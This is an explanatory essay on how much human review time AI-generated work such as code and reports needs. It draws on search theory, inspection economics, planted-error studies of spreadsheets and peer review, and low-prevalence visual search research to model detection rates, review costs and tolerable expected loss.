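# How much human review time AI output needs, and how to tell whether it was enough

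## What it means for review time to be adequate

In human review of AI output, a person examines an AI system's finished work and can accept, correct or reject it. The work may be code, a report or a recommended loan decision. Laws and company policies rely heavily on this review, yet organisations usually set the time for it according to deadlines and headcount, and rarely by estimating how long it takes to catch the errors.

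Suppose a programmer at an online shop has ten minutes to review a pull request (a proposed change to the shop's main code) written by an AI system. The change is 200 lines long and alters how the shop calculates refunds. The length of the review alone doesn't show whether it is adequate. One would also need to know how likely the change is to contain an error, what share of such errors this programmer finds in ten minutes, how much that share would rise in twenty or sixty minutes, and how much a wrong refund rule would cost the shop once it went live.

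An error here means a fault in the work that matters to its user. Programmers also call it a defect. In *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) offers a practical test by counting as a defect whatever the owner of the task would send back, such as a wrong figure or a fabricated citation. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds, so a programmer who finds three errors out of five has a detection rate of 60%. This rate means little unless we know which errors it counts, because the same person may catch every misnamed variable and miss every rounding mistake.

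The review rate is the amount of work a person examines per hour. For example, reviewing 200 lines in ten minutes is a rate of 1,200 lines an hour. Slowing down should help a reviewer catch more errors, but only up to a point. A programmer who doesn't know the tax rule behind a refund will not notice a violation of it, however long the review lasts. A reviewer's detection ceiling is the detection rate they approach as review time increases. The stakes are the loss an undetected error would cause.

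### Three standards of adequacy

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for human oversight of AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) sets a time condition for genuine review: the "decision window exceeds the time a competent reviewer needs". This condition is sensible, but it doesn't specify what the reviewer needs the time for. People who argue about adequate review time tend to mean one of three things by it, and they often shift from one meaning to another.

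The least demanding standard is a reading standard, which counts review as long enough if the person could have read the item in that time. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and put average silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, so ten minutes covers about 2,400 words. The paper gives no comparable figure for code. The reading standard is good for exposing sham review, since someone who approved a 5,000-word report after four minutes almost certainly did not read it all. Meeting the standard is much weaker evidence that the review was adequate, because checking a sentence against its source involves more than reading it.

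In a thought experiment by Lijo, two analysts use the same AI system to draft a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. One checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Six minutes is plenty of time to read a page, but the second analyst never checked the figures against the filings. Lijo counts the 28-minute difference as borrowed, because the two wrong figures are still in the brief and the consequences will depend on who finds them later.

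Under a stricter detection standard, a review must last long enough to find a stated share of errors of a named kind, such as 80%. A large advantage of this standard is that an organisation can measure its reviewers against the target. Its weakness is that it gives no basis for choosing the target, and 80% may be higher than a slide deck needs but dangerously low for a drug dose.

Hence the loss standard, on which review is long enough when the expected loss from the errors that remain is tolerable. Some invented numbers for the refund change show how it works. Suppose that one change in five of this kind contains an error, that ten minutes of review finds 60% of such errors, and that each one that gets through costs the shop $5,000. If no change has more than one error, and programmers correctly fix what they find, the expected remaining loss per change is

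p × (1 − d) × S = 0.20 × (1 − 0.60) × $5,000 = $400,

where p is the chance of an error, d the detection rate and S the stakes. Say that reading the 200 lines takes eight minutes and that the shop is willing to bear $100 per change. The review then passes the reading standard with two minutes to spare and misses the loss standard by a factor of four. It also passes a detection standard, if somebody happened to set the target at 60%.

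| Case | Chance of an error | Detection rate | Loss per error | Expected remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rules, ten minutes | 20% | 60% | $5,000 | $400 |
| Refund rules, unlimited time, ceiling of 80% | 20% | 80% | $5,000 | $200 |
| Refund rules, ten minutes, more accurate AI system | 4% | 60% | $5,000 | $80 |
| Label on an internal page, ten minutes | 20% | 60% | $50 | $4 |

The row with unlimited time shows that adding minutes cannot always make review adequate. To get down to $100, the shop needs a detection rate of 90%, but this programmer can reach only 80%, however long the review takes. The shop must instead add a second review (an independent re-examination of work that one person has already reviewed), write an automatic test, or make the change easy to undo. Ghanem ranks reversibility above every other consideration in deciding how much autonomy to allow an AI system,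 because it "converts an error into a cost".

Reviewing the label on the internal page, by contrast, costs more than it saves. At $90 an hour, ten minutes of a programmer's time costs $15 and prevents an average of $6 of loss. Whether review time is adequate therefore depends both on whether the loss is tolerable and on whether the next minute of review would save more than it costs. Working out the second requires a curve of detection against time.

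Financial auditors already follow a roughly similar rule. The PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, defines detection risk as the risk that an auditor's procedures will miss a misstatement that exists and could be material, which is in effect one minus the detection rate. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the higher the risk of a material misstatement, the lower the detection risk has to be, and the more evidence the auditor has to gather. Auditors can lower detection risk by changing the nature or timing of their procedures as well as the extent, so a better test can replace a longer one. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act similarly requires oversight of high-risk AI systems to be "commensurate with the risks", but it doesn't specify a number of minutes or a detection rate.

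To apply the loss standard, someone has to decide how much loss an error would cause. Lijo gives no default because a wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong colour on a slide do different amounts of harm. The standard also concerns expected loss, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a review was adequate. An adequate review will sometimes miss an error, and a thirty-second glance will often let no errors through, because four in five changes had nothing wrong with them.

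### What is different about AI output

The arithmetic so far applies equally to work by people. AI changes its inputs, beginning with volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that face a flood of AI-assisted submissions, states the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs "at the required depth", and C is the reviewer hours available. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The inequality itself is hard to dispute, but L is hard to set because nobody can state the required depth without first choosing a standard of adequacy.

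Suppose the shop's reviewers have 1,000 minutes a week, enough for 100 changes at ten minutes each. If one change in five is faulty and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, eight errors get through every week. The shop then adopts the more accurate AI system from the table, whose changes are faulty only 4% of the time, and the number of changes rises to 500 a week. Eight errors would still get through if reviewers kept catching 60%, but they now have only two minutes per change. If the detection rate fell to 30% as a result, 14 errors would get through each week, even though the new system's changes are faulty one-fifth as often. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company through a drive to double its output and found that demand for review did outgrow capacity.

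Clumsy prose or untidy code from a person often hints at careless thinking, and reviewers use such hints to decide where to slow down. But generative models, as Naito notes, produce fluent text whether or not it is accurate. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, call the same quality in code "surface plausibility" and propose that it makes reviewers look less closely and so miss more. They also propose that reviewers who distrust AI code read it more closely, find more and take longer. They built this theory from practitioners' blog posts and Reddit threads, and they offer it as a set of claims to test. The worst case for any reviewer is a silent defect, an error that passes the available automatic checks and shows no sign of failure, because nothing on the page shows where to spend extra time.

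The reviewer also took no part in making the work. That is true of ordinary code review too, but when a colleague writes a change, someone formed the intention behind it and can explain it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that reviewers of human work can also go by the author's track record and familiarity with that part of the system. These signals weaken with an AI-written change, and the reviewer may not know whether the person who submitted it understands it. An AI system can produce an explanation and tests on request, but the reviewer then has to judge whether those are any good. Agarwal and colleagues argue that reviewers of such code must reconstruct its intent before they can check anything against it. If they are right, the programmer will need some of the ten minutes to work out what the refund code is for.

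Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, stress that it can persist even when more accurate, contradictory information is available. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on automated decision aids, Skitka distinguished omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the aid failed to detect it, from commission errors, in which they follow the aid's wrong advice without verifying it or despite evidence against it.

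Allowing time for review does not ensure that the reviewer spends it checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) define effective oversight as recognising when closer evaluation is needed and re-engaging at the right moment. They point out that someone can keep prompting, scrolling and approving while evaluating very little. A ten-minute review may therefore include much less than ten minutes of checking.

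### What each kind of evidence can show

The detection rate is the hardest quantity in the refund example to observe, because errors that reviewers miss aren't recorded at the time. Suppose the shop's log shows that reviewers found 12 errors in 100 changes last month. The log would be the same whether 20 changes were faulty and reviewers found 60% of the errors, missing 8, or 30 were faulty and they found 40%, missing 18.

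Experimenters get around this by planting errors in the work, so that they know how many there are to find. Dissanayake and colleagues gave people a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes silently defective and sometimes visibly broken. Researchers can measure a detection rate directly this way, but to learn how detection changes with review time, they must also vary the time or record when each error was found. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than naturally occurring ones.

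Records of everyday review are more realistic than experiments and very plentiful. One study, by He and colleagues, drew on 196,212 pull requests. Such records can show how fast people review and how many errors they report, but not how many they miss. They can also easily mislead about the effect of review time, because reviewers tend to spend longer on items that look difficult. Cases where an institution changed review time for reasons unrelated to the item are better evidence of that effect. For example, a patent examiner may be allowed fewer hours after a promotion. But in these cases the harm may take years to surface, and people rather than AI produced most of the work being reviewed.

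In cervical cancer screening, US law caps the number of slides a person may examine in a day. That is evidence on whether an organisation can write down and enforce a time budget, meaning the review time allotted to an item or the most items a reviewer may examine in a day. To find out whether the budget is the right size, an organisation has to recheck work it has already passed. Lijo's method is a blind audit, an independent check of finished work by someone who does not know how it was produced. Auditing a random sample gives an estimate of how many errors are getting through in the organisation's own work, with its own reviewers and AI system. The estimate will be too low wherever the auditor and the reviewer miss the same errors.

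## How detection rises with time, and how much time the stakes justify

To decide whether a longer review would be worth paying for, the shop needs a curve showing how detection rises with time. Such a curve already exists for finding submarines. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) traces the theory of optimal search to a US Navy research group during the Second World War. Koopman's *The Theory of Search* (1957), the last in a series of three papers on the subject, reworked a chapter of a confidential report.

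### From a search at sea to a review

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives Koopman's basic formula step by step. Suppose a plane's crew is searching an area of sea, of size A, for a raft that stays still and is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The crew always sees the raft if the plane passes close enough and never sees it otherwise, so the plane sweeps a strip of fixed width W. It flies at speed v along a random path, with the position of each stretch independent of the others.

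In t hours the plane sweeps an area of Wvt, counting overlaps more than once. Cut the flight into n equal stretches. Each has a chance of Wvt/nA of passing over the raft, so the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − Wvt/nA)^n. As n grows, this approaches e^(−Wvt/A). The chance of having found the raft by time t is therefore

1 − e^(−λt), where λ = Wv/A.

The constant λ is the detection rate, which is higher for a faster plane or a wider strip and lower for a larger sea. A random flight long enough to sweep the whole area once finds the raft only 63% of the time, because it crosses some patches more than once and misses others. A plane with the same perfect view, flying in evenly spaced parallel lines, would be certain to find it. The U.S. Coast Guard therefore treats random search as a lower bound on what an organised search should achieve.

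The random-search curve is a reasonable first guess for review, even though programmers don't read code at random. Searching in order helps much less when the searcher can look straight at the target and miss it. In one of the Coast Guard's examples, the observer sees over a wider strip but has only a one in four chance of spotting the raft on each pass. With the same total effort as a single full sweep, perfectly spaced lines then find the raft 68% of the time, barely better than a random path. A reviewer who reads every line in order but often misses errors is in a similar position.

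The curve needs one change. In the Navy's problem, a searcher with enough time eventually finds the target, and *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* proves this for a broad class of search plans. Reviewers have a detection ceiling, so the curve for review is

D(t) = a(1 − e^(−λt)),

where D(t) is the detection rate after t hours and a is the ceiling. In the refund example, the ceiling was 80% and ten minutes of review found 60% of errors. If the curve is right, twenty minutes would find 75% and an hour just under 80%.

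The best support for this shape comes from visual inspection. *Two-component model of security inspection*, by Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, tested a model that splits inspection into search and decision. In the study, 416 airport screeners viewed 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. A screener can miss a bomb by never looking at the right part of the image, which more time can fix, or by looking at it and misjudging it, which more time may not fix. Detection rises with time as the first kind of miss becomes less common, while the second kind sets the ceiling. The model fitted the screeners' response times well, with an average r² (the share of variation the model accounts for) above 0.8.

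However, the screeners chose when to answer, so they might have found some of the bombs missed at the flat part of the curve if they had searched longer. Ghylin and colleagues also disguised the detection figures for security reasons, so their paper doesn't give the actual ceiling. Reviewing a 200-line change also involves much more reasoning than these decisions, which took seconds, so an organisation would have to estimate a and λ from its own reviews.

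### The cost of an hour against the loss it prevents

Let c be the hourly cost of review, q the chance that an item contains a serious error, and L the loss if that error gets through. (These last two were p and S in the refund example.) The expected cost of reviewing for t hours is

ct + qL(1 − D(t)).

Review is worth continuing as long as the next minute prevents more loss than it costs. After t hours, review prevents loss at a rate of qLaλe^(−λt) dollars an hour. That rate is highest at the start and falls as fewer findable errors remain, meaning errors the reviewer would find eventually. The best time to stop is when it has dropped to c, which gives

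t* = (1/λ) ln(qLaλ/c).

If qLaλ/c is below 1, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and t* is zero.

Inspection researchers have used this reasoning for decades. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) compared seven studies, found a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy across products, and gave a method for finding the most economical speed. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) used the random-search model to derive the best speed when inspecting for several types of fault at once.

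Suppose a reviewer costs $100 an hour and has a ceiling of 80%, and one item in twenty contains a serious error. If λ is 2 per hour, the reviewer finds 63% of the findable errors in the first half hour and 63% of the rest in the next.

| Loss if the error gets through | Best review time | Detection rate | Cost of review | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | none | 0% | $0 | $50 |
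| $10,000 | 1.0 hours | 70% | $104 | $150 |
| $100,000 | 2.2 hours | 79% | $219 | $1,050 |
| $1 million | 3.3 hours | 80% | $334 | $10,050 |
| $10 million | 4.5 hours | 80% | $449 | $100,050 |

The best review time grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds the same 69 minutes, so a $10 million decision justifies about 4.5 hours, roughly twice as long as the $100,000 item. After 4.5 hours, the remaining findable errors account for only $50 of expected loss, and another hour would cost $100 to remove $43 of it.

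Nearly all the remaining loss comes from errors this reviewer would miss however long the review lasted. The expected loss from those errors is q(1 − a)L, or $100,000 in the last row. Raising the detection ceiling, a, from 80% to 90%, perhaps with a specialist or a better test, would save $50,000, the cost of 500 hours of this reviewer's time. At high stakes, who does the review and with what tools soon matters more than how long it takes. Training may help too. In the airport study, screeners who had completed an average of 88 training sessions were more accurate than untrained screeners and found a bomb faster, in an average of 5.7 seconds compared with 9.1.

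The formula is far more sensitive to λ than to the stakes. Suppose the shop budgets 2.2 hours for a $100,000 item. If the true loss is $200,000, the budget is 21 minutes too short, and the mistake costs about $15 per item. If instead the reviewer finds errors at half the assumed speed, the budget is an hour and a half too short, and the mistake costs nearly $200. An organisation that has debated what an error would cost, but never measured how quickly its reviewers find errors, would probably gain more from measuring that speed.

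### When the organisation has a fixed limit on loss

Keeping the expected loss below a fixed limit can require a different amount of review time from minimising cost. For the $100,000 item, a limit of $2,000 requires a detection rate of 60%, which takes 42 minutes. A limit of $1,010 takes three hours, longer than the cost calculation justifies. No amount of review can meet a limit of $900, because the errors that review can't catch have an expected cost of $1,000.

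The refund change shows the same conflict. At $90 an hour, the formula gives 31 minutes of review instead of ten, but the expected loss would still be $211, over twice the $100 that the shop was willing to accept.

The choice between the cost formula and a fixed limit depends partly on who bears the loss. The formula treats a dollar lost by a customer as equal to a dollar paid to a reviewer, and it produces shorter reviews when reviewers are expensive. Patients harmed by a wrong dose would reasonably object to that, so a fixed limit makes more sense when other people bear the harm. The formula also uses average losses, which suits a company that reviews thousands of small changes. A fixed limit makes more sense for a company that a single $10 million error would bankrupt.

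Two tiny studies give little reason to expect that reviewers will slow down by the right amount on their own when the stakes rise. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search* (Drury and Chi, 1995), ten students inspected circuit boards while the researchers varied how common faults were and what mistakes cost. The students searched systematically and stopped after one or two complete passes, which was the best policy under the researchers' model. Each minute of a pass covers new ground, so a pass worth starting is usually worth finishing. But when the students were looking for just one kind of fault, the point at which they stopped depended only on which kind it was. This may not have been a mistake, since the same number of passes can be best over a range of costs. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance*, which tested a more complex task, ten people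 often fell back on simpler rules.

### Where the curve fails

The curve assumes that λ stays constant throughout the review. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in a report on aircraft inspection that visual fatigue makes people less efficient during prolonged work. They work increasingly hard to keep up their performance, but it eventually declines anyway. Although a tired reviewer finds less per hour, fatigue may lengthen the best review time. If λ halves after two hours, the $10 million item justifies 6.3 hours instead of 4.5. Handing the work to a rested colleague after two hours could avoid much of the extra time if the colleague can pick it up quickly.

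A more serious problem is that the curve treats all findable errors as equally easy to find, although some are obvious and others are subtle. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) describes the exponential form as fairly realistic for many military searches but as having "definite drawbacks" in other uses. Suppose that λ still averages 2 per hour but varies between errors, following an exponential distribution. The detection curve becomes a(1 − 1/(1 + 2t)). It starts just as steep but then rises more slowly, because the errors that remain are mostly the difficult ones. The best review time rises from 2.2 to 4.0 hours for the $100,000 item, and from 4.5 to 44 hours for the $10 million item.

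The best review time grows with the logarithm of the stakes only if the findable errors are about equally hard to find. If their difficulty varies widely enough, the best time grows roughly with the square root of the stakes. Finding out which rule applies requires measuring what reviewers find late in long reviews, not just in the first half hour, because the detection curves differ most in the later hours.

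Reviewers also find some errors only once they understand the work deeply. The FAA report distinguishes routine inspection from cases where inspectors must reason from their knowledge of the aircraft, such as when an instrument shows a pattern they have never seen. It describes this reasoning as slow and error-prone, and says people tend to take shortcuts to reduce the strain. A programmer who has to work out what the refund code is for may find nothing serious in the first twenty minutes, then several errors soon after. Similarly, someone who learned the tax rule on the second day of a review would find more errors after detection had seemed to reach its limit.

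The simplest correction is to add a start-up time before the curve rises. A half-hour start-up lengthens every worthwhile review by half an hour and also makes fewer reviews worthwhile. In the worked example, it raises the smallest loss that justifies any review from $1,250 to about $3,900. If Agarwal and colleagues are right that reviewers of AI-written code must first work out what it is meant to do, start-up time will matter more for such code than for a colleague's familiar work.

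### Many items and too few hours

So far each item has had as much time as it justified. Usually a team has a fixed number of hours to divide among many items, and an hour spent on one is an hour taken from another. To prevent the most loss, the team should divide its time so that the next minute would prevent the same expected loss on every item under review. Otherwise it could do better by moving a minute from one item to another. It should skip any item on which even the first minute would prevent less than that. The best time for each item is then

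t = (1/λ) ln(qLaλ/μ),

which is the earlier formula with the hourly cost c replaced by μ, the expected loss that one more hour of review would prevent. De Guenin solved the allocation problem without assuming any particular curve, so the approach doesn't depend on the exponential form.

Suppose a reviewer has three hours for three items from the earlier table, with losses of $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. Together, the items justify 6.6 hours of review. The reviewer does best by skipping the $10,000 item, spending 55 minutes on the $100,000 item, and spending two hours and five minutes on the $1 million item. This leaves an expected loss of about $12,800, compared with $17,100 if each item got an hour. Here μ is about $1,260, so an extra hour of review would initially prevent loss at more than twelve times the rate it costs. That is a strong case for hiring another reviewer, but a manager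 would miss it by checking only whether each item got an hour.

When items have equal stakes, the curve implies that reviewers should spread their time thinly. The shop with 1,000 minutes for 500 changes could spend two minutes on each and find 19% of the errors, or ten minutes on a random fifth of them and find 12%. This reverses if reviewers need two minutes to understand a change before they can find any errors in it. Two-minute reviews would then find nothing, while ten-minute reviews of a fifth of the changes would still find about 11% of all errors. In that case, a team that is short of hours should review fewer items properly and openly leave the rest unreviewed.

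More accurate AI reduces the need for review by less than one might hope, because the best review time per item also depends on the logarithm of q. Suppose each item has $100,000 at stake and, as with the shop's new AI system, errors per item fall to one-fifth while the number of items rises fivefold. The best review time per item falls from 2.2 hours to 1.4, but the total review time more than triples.

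Naito examines what happens when the need for review keeps growing. In his condition V × L ≤ C, L was the reviewer time that each item needs. Since L now stands for a loss, write τ for that time, so the condition becomes V × τ ≤ C. Suppose the hours needed, V × τ, grow by a fraction g each year, like compound interest. Reviewer capacity grows by a fixed amount each year, equal to a fraction b of its starting level. If capacity begins at s times the need, the need exceeds it when

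(1 + g)^t > s(1 + bt).

Taking logarithms turns this into t ln(1 + g) > ln s + ln(1 + bt). The left side rises in a straight line, while the right side rises more and more slowly, so the left eventually overtakes the right however large s and b are. If an office starts with twice the hours it needs and adds a tenth of its original capacity each year, but the need grows by 30% a year, it runs short after 3.9 years.

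Extra capacity therefore delays the shortage by less than one might expect. Naito calculates that if the need for review grows 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones the shortage by 2.6 years, assuming capacity doesn't otherwise grow. Even a permanent 95% cut in the work to be reviewed postpones it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth in need does more in the long run. Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles the time left, and the shortage never arrives if capacity can keep growing at the same percentage rate as the need, or faster.

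Naito calls the mathematics elementary, and the result depends heavily on its premises. He does not calibrate the capacity condition, and he has no direct evidence that review time per item is growing. He suggests that growth in volume of 10% to 27% a year is plausible while AI use spreads, but not established. His argument applies to institutions such as patent offices, where anyone may submit work and no mechanical check can establish that it is correct. The online shop is in an easier position because it can set the number of changes its AI system produces each week to fit its reviewers' hours.

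## Planted-error experiments with text, spreadsheets, manuscripts and images

Experimenters who plant errors know how many there are to find, so they can measure the detection rate directly. The design also allows fair comparisons between ways of reviewing. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and randomly assigned 420 reviewers to five groups. The groups differed in whether reviewers knew who the authors were and whether they had to sign their reports. Everyone read the same altered paper, so a large difference in how many weaknesses the groups found would suggest that those conditions mattered.

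The spreadsheet and manuscript experiments below varied things such as format or training rather than review time, and at most recorded how long people took. Each detection rate is therefore only one point on the curve of errors found against review time. Suppose reviewers find 63% of errors in an hour. If they have no detection ceiling and a λ of 1 per hour, a second hour would take them to 86%. If they had already reached a ceiling of 63% after twenty minutes, they would find no more errors in the second hour.

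### Misspellings, wrong words and familiar text

In two eye-tracking experiments on proofreading, people caught wrong words, such as "form" in place of "from", less often than misspellings that aren't words, such as "teh". A reader can spot "teh" on its own but has to follow the sentence to catch "form". A spelling checker would flag "teh" but not "form", so the wrong word is a small example of a silent defect. People also caught fewer errors in function words, such as "of" and "the", than in content words, such as nouns and verbs.

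A sentence with no spelling or grammar mistakes can still be false. If a shop allows refunds for 14 days and a report gives the period as 30 days, the reviewer has to look up the policy to find the error. A pace that suits proofreading may therefore be too fast for checking facts. Being a quick reader may not help much either. In the eye-tracking experiments, fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems) predicted how well people proofread, but reading comprehension and processing speed did not.

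Eye-tracking work gives little support to many writers' feeling that their own mistakes are the hardest to see. If the effect exists, it may be because writers read what they meant to write. *The generation effect in reading and proofreading* (Daneman and Stainton, 1993) began the experimental study of this question, using a natural writing task followed by proofreading. In the later eye-tracking work, the first experiment found no such effect. In the second, participants studied their own text until they were overfamiliar with it, and the difference was still weak and not statistically significant. Someone reviewing an AI system's report for the first time should avoid the problem anyway, but a person who has steered the same report through six drafts might not.

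### Spreadsheets

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and had 60 undergraduates each inspect it alone. They found 63% of the errors, even though he tried to stop them from rushing. Participants in eight laboratory experiments, 982 people in total, also found 63% of planted errors. Panko's attempt to prevent rushing makes it more likely that his students found about as many errors as they could, but only a longer session could have confirmed this.

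In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) gave 113 MBA students a one-page spreadsheet, also with eight errors, in one of five formats. The students found about half of the errors. Those with a printed copy found more than those with only a screen, but took longer. They may have found more because they spent more time, or paper may be both easier to check and slower to handle. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it varied the format and not the time.

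An inspection that finds 63% of errors still leaves many spreadsheets with mistakes. In laboratory studies, people typically get between 1% and 5% of cells wrong. If 2% of cells are wrong and errors occur independently, 64% of 50-cell spreadsheets contain at least one error. Finding and fixing 63% of the errors reduces that share to 31%.

An average detection rate isn't enough to predict how much additional reviewers would contribute, because reviewers may tend to miss the same errors. If three people each found 63% of the errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would find 95%. Suppose instead that half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and that each person finds 90% of the easy ones and 36% of the hard ones. Each person still finds 63% overall, but the three together find only 87%, and almost all the errors they miss are hard.

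### Manuscripts sent to journal reviewers

Experts also miss many errors, even when they have plenty of time. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues disguised three published papers about randomised trials and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. They sent the papers, a few months apart, to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a day of training, another received a self-study package and a third group got neither.

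In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Reviewers in the training groups spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and the others 109, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a pooled analysis of trials, so they weren't skimming.

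Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. In the untrained group, 76% correctly recommended rejecting the second paper, although they had found an average of only 2.13 of its nine major errors. A journal editor may need only one fatal flaw to reject a paper, but a company that intends to correct an AI-written report and then use it needs to find all the major errors, which can take a much longer review.

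Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, though, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had less reason to stop and still found fewer errors. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

Training helped reviewers find more errors in roughly the same time, which suggests that it changed λ or the ceiling. On the second paper, reviewers who had studied the package found an average of 3.14 major errors and those who had attended the workshop found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. The benefit was no longer statistically clear on the third paper, about six months after the training. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

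All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones, but they found slightly more errors in it than in the second. This is weak evidence about the effect of review time, because the papers were different and the reviewers had already practised on the first two.

The reviewers also knew that the papers were part of a study. Some discovered that the papers were altered versions of published articles, and so looked harder. Others may have made less effort because no real publication depended on their work. Only 48% of the people the researchers assessed for the trial took part, which is another reason not to treat 30% as the detection rate of medical reviewers in general.

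### When errors become rare

Eight errors on one page is unusually many. In everyday review, most items may contain none, and people search differently when they rarely find anything. Psychologists have studied this mainly through visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a letter or a weapon, among other objects. They call the share of images that contain a target its prevalence. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when prevalence was 50% and 30% when it was 1%.

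In the leading explanation of this low-prevalence effect, people who rarely see a target demand more evidence before they report one, and they also give up sooner. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no decisions, separates the demand for evidence from the ability to tell targets apart from everything else. It defines

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of targets that people report, F is the share of target-free images in which they wrongly report one, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well people distinguish targets. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they want before answering yes.

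*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports figures that can be put into these formulas. At 50% prevalence, people found 58% of targets and raised false alarms on 2% of target-free images. At 10% prevalence, they found 40% and raised false alarms on 0.4%. Calculated from these averages, d′ rises only slightly, from 2.3 to 2.4, while c rises from 0.9 to 1.5. People could tell images with targets from those without about as well at both prevalences, but they were more reluctant to report a target at 10%.

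*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because effects tended to be larger in small studies and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift did not differ reliably between novices and professionals such as radiologists.

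Demanding more evidence when errors are rare is sensible if a miss costs no more than a false alarm. In signal detection theory, the evidence in favour of an error should outweigh

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where p is the prevalence. With equal costs, this threshold is 1 at 50% prevalence and 9 at 10%. But if a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold at 10% is back to 1. For the online shop, a false alarm might waste ten minutes of a programmer's time, or $15, while a missed refund error costs $5,000. Even if only one change in a hundred were faulty, the threshold would be about 0.3, so the programmer should follow up fairly weak suspicions. A programmer who shifted like the people in these experiments would be moving in the wrong direction.

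Making people take longer does not reliably fix the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues cite evidence that forced delays can reduce the shift, but Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list a delay before answering among the remedies that failed to eliminate the effect. In other experiments, eye trackers showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but this did not make them search more thoroughly. Evidence on whether it helps to have two people search is mixed.

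Becker and colleagues had more success by changing how often people saw a target. Students searched for a letter T that rarely appeared among Ls, and the researchers mixed in extra displays that all contained a T, telling the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays. They also took longer to answer correctly that there was no target, averaging 2.99 seconds compared with 2.76 without the extra displays. The benefit went mainly to targets that resembled the planted ones, so planting errors in live work may mainly help reviewers find similar errors.

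Some misses occur because people who have answered "no" hundreds of times can press the key before they have finished thinking. When experimenters let them correct their last answer, they catch some of their mistakes. A reviewer who approves one AI-written change after another could develop the same habit, and letting reviewers withdraw an approval would take very little effort.

### What happens as AI output becomes more accurate

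More accurate AI makes errors rarer, so the low-prevalence effect could offset part of the gain. The effect may be even stronger for kinds of error that hardly ever occur. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a game in which players searched for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

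The number of errors that get through is the number of items multiplied by the prevalence of errors and the share missed. The table applies the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment and the game to 10,000 items, taking the game's two error frequencies as 1% and 0.1%.

| Task | Prevalence | Targets in 10,000 items | Share missed | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory search | 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 |
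| Laboratory search | 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Search game | 1% | 100 | 8% | 8 |
| Search game | 0.1% | 10 | 73% | 7 |

In the laboratory, making targets fifty times rarer cut the number missed by a factor of about twelve, but in the game, making them ten times rarer would have barely reduced the number missed. If reviewing AI output followed the same pattern as the game, and an organisation doubled its output because its system had become more accurate, almost twice as many errors would get through as before. The game is weak evidence for this, however, because its rare items may also have been harder to recognise.

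*Hacking The Human*, which used an email task, is the closest test of whether these findings apply outside visual search. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of messages. The paper describes a "prevalence paradox", in which people become worse at catching the attacks that remain as automatic filters remove more of them. Someone reviewing the output of an increasingly accurate AI system is in a similar position. But deciding whether an email is malicious is far simpler than following a 200-line program or a long argument, so the size of the effect in such work is a guess.

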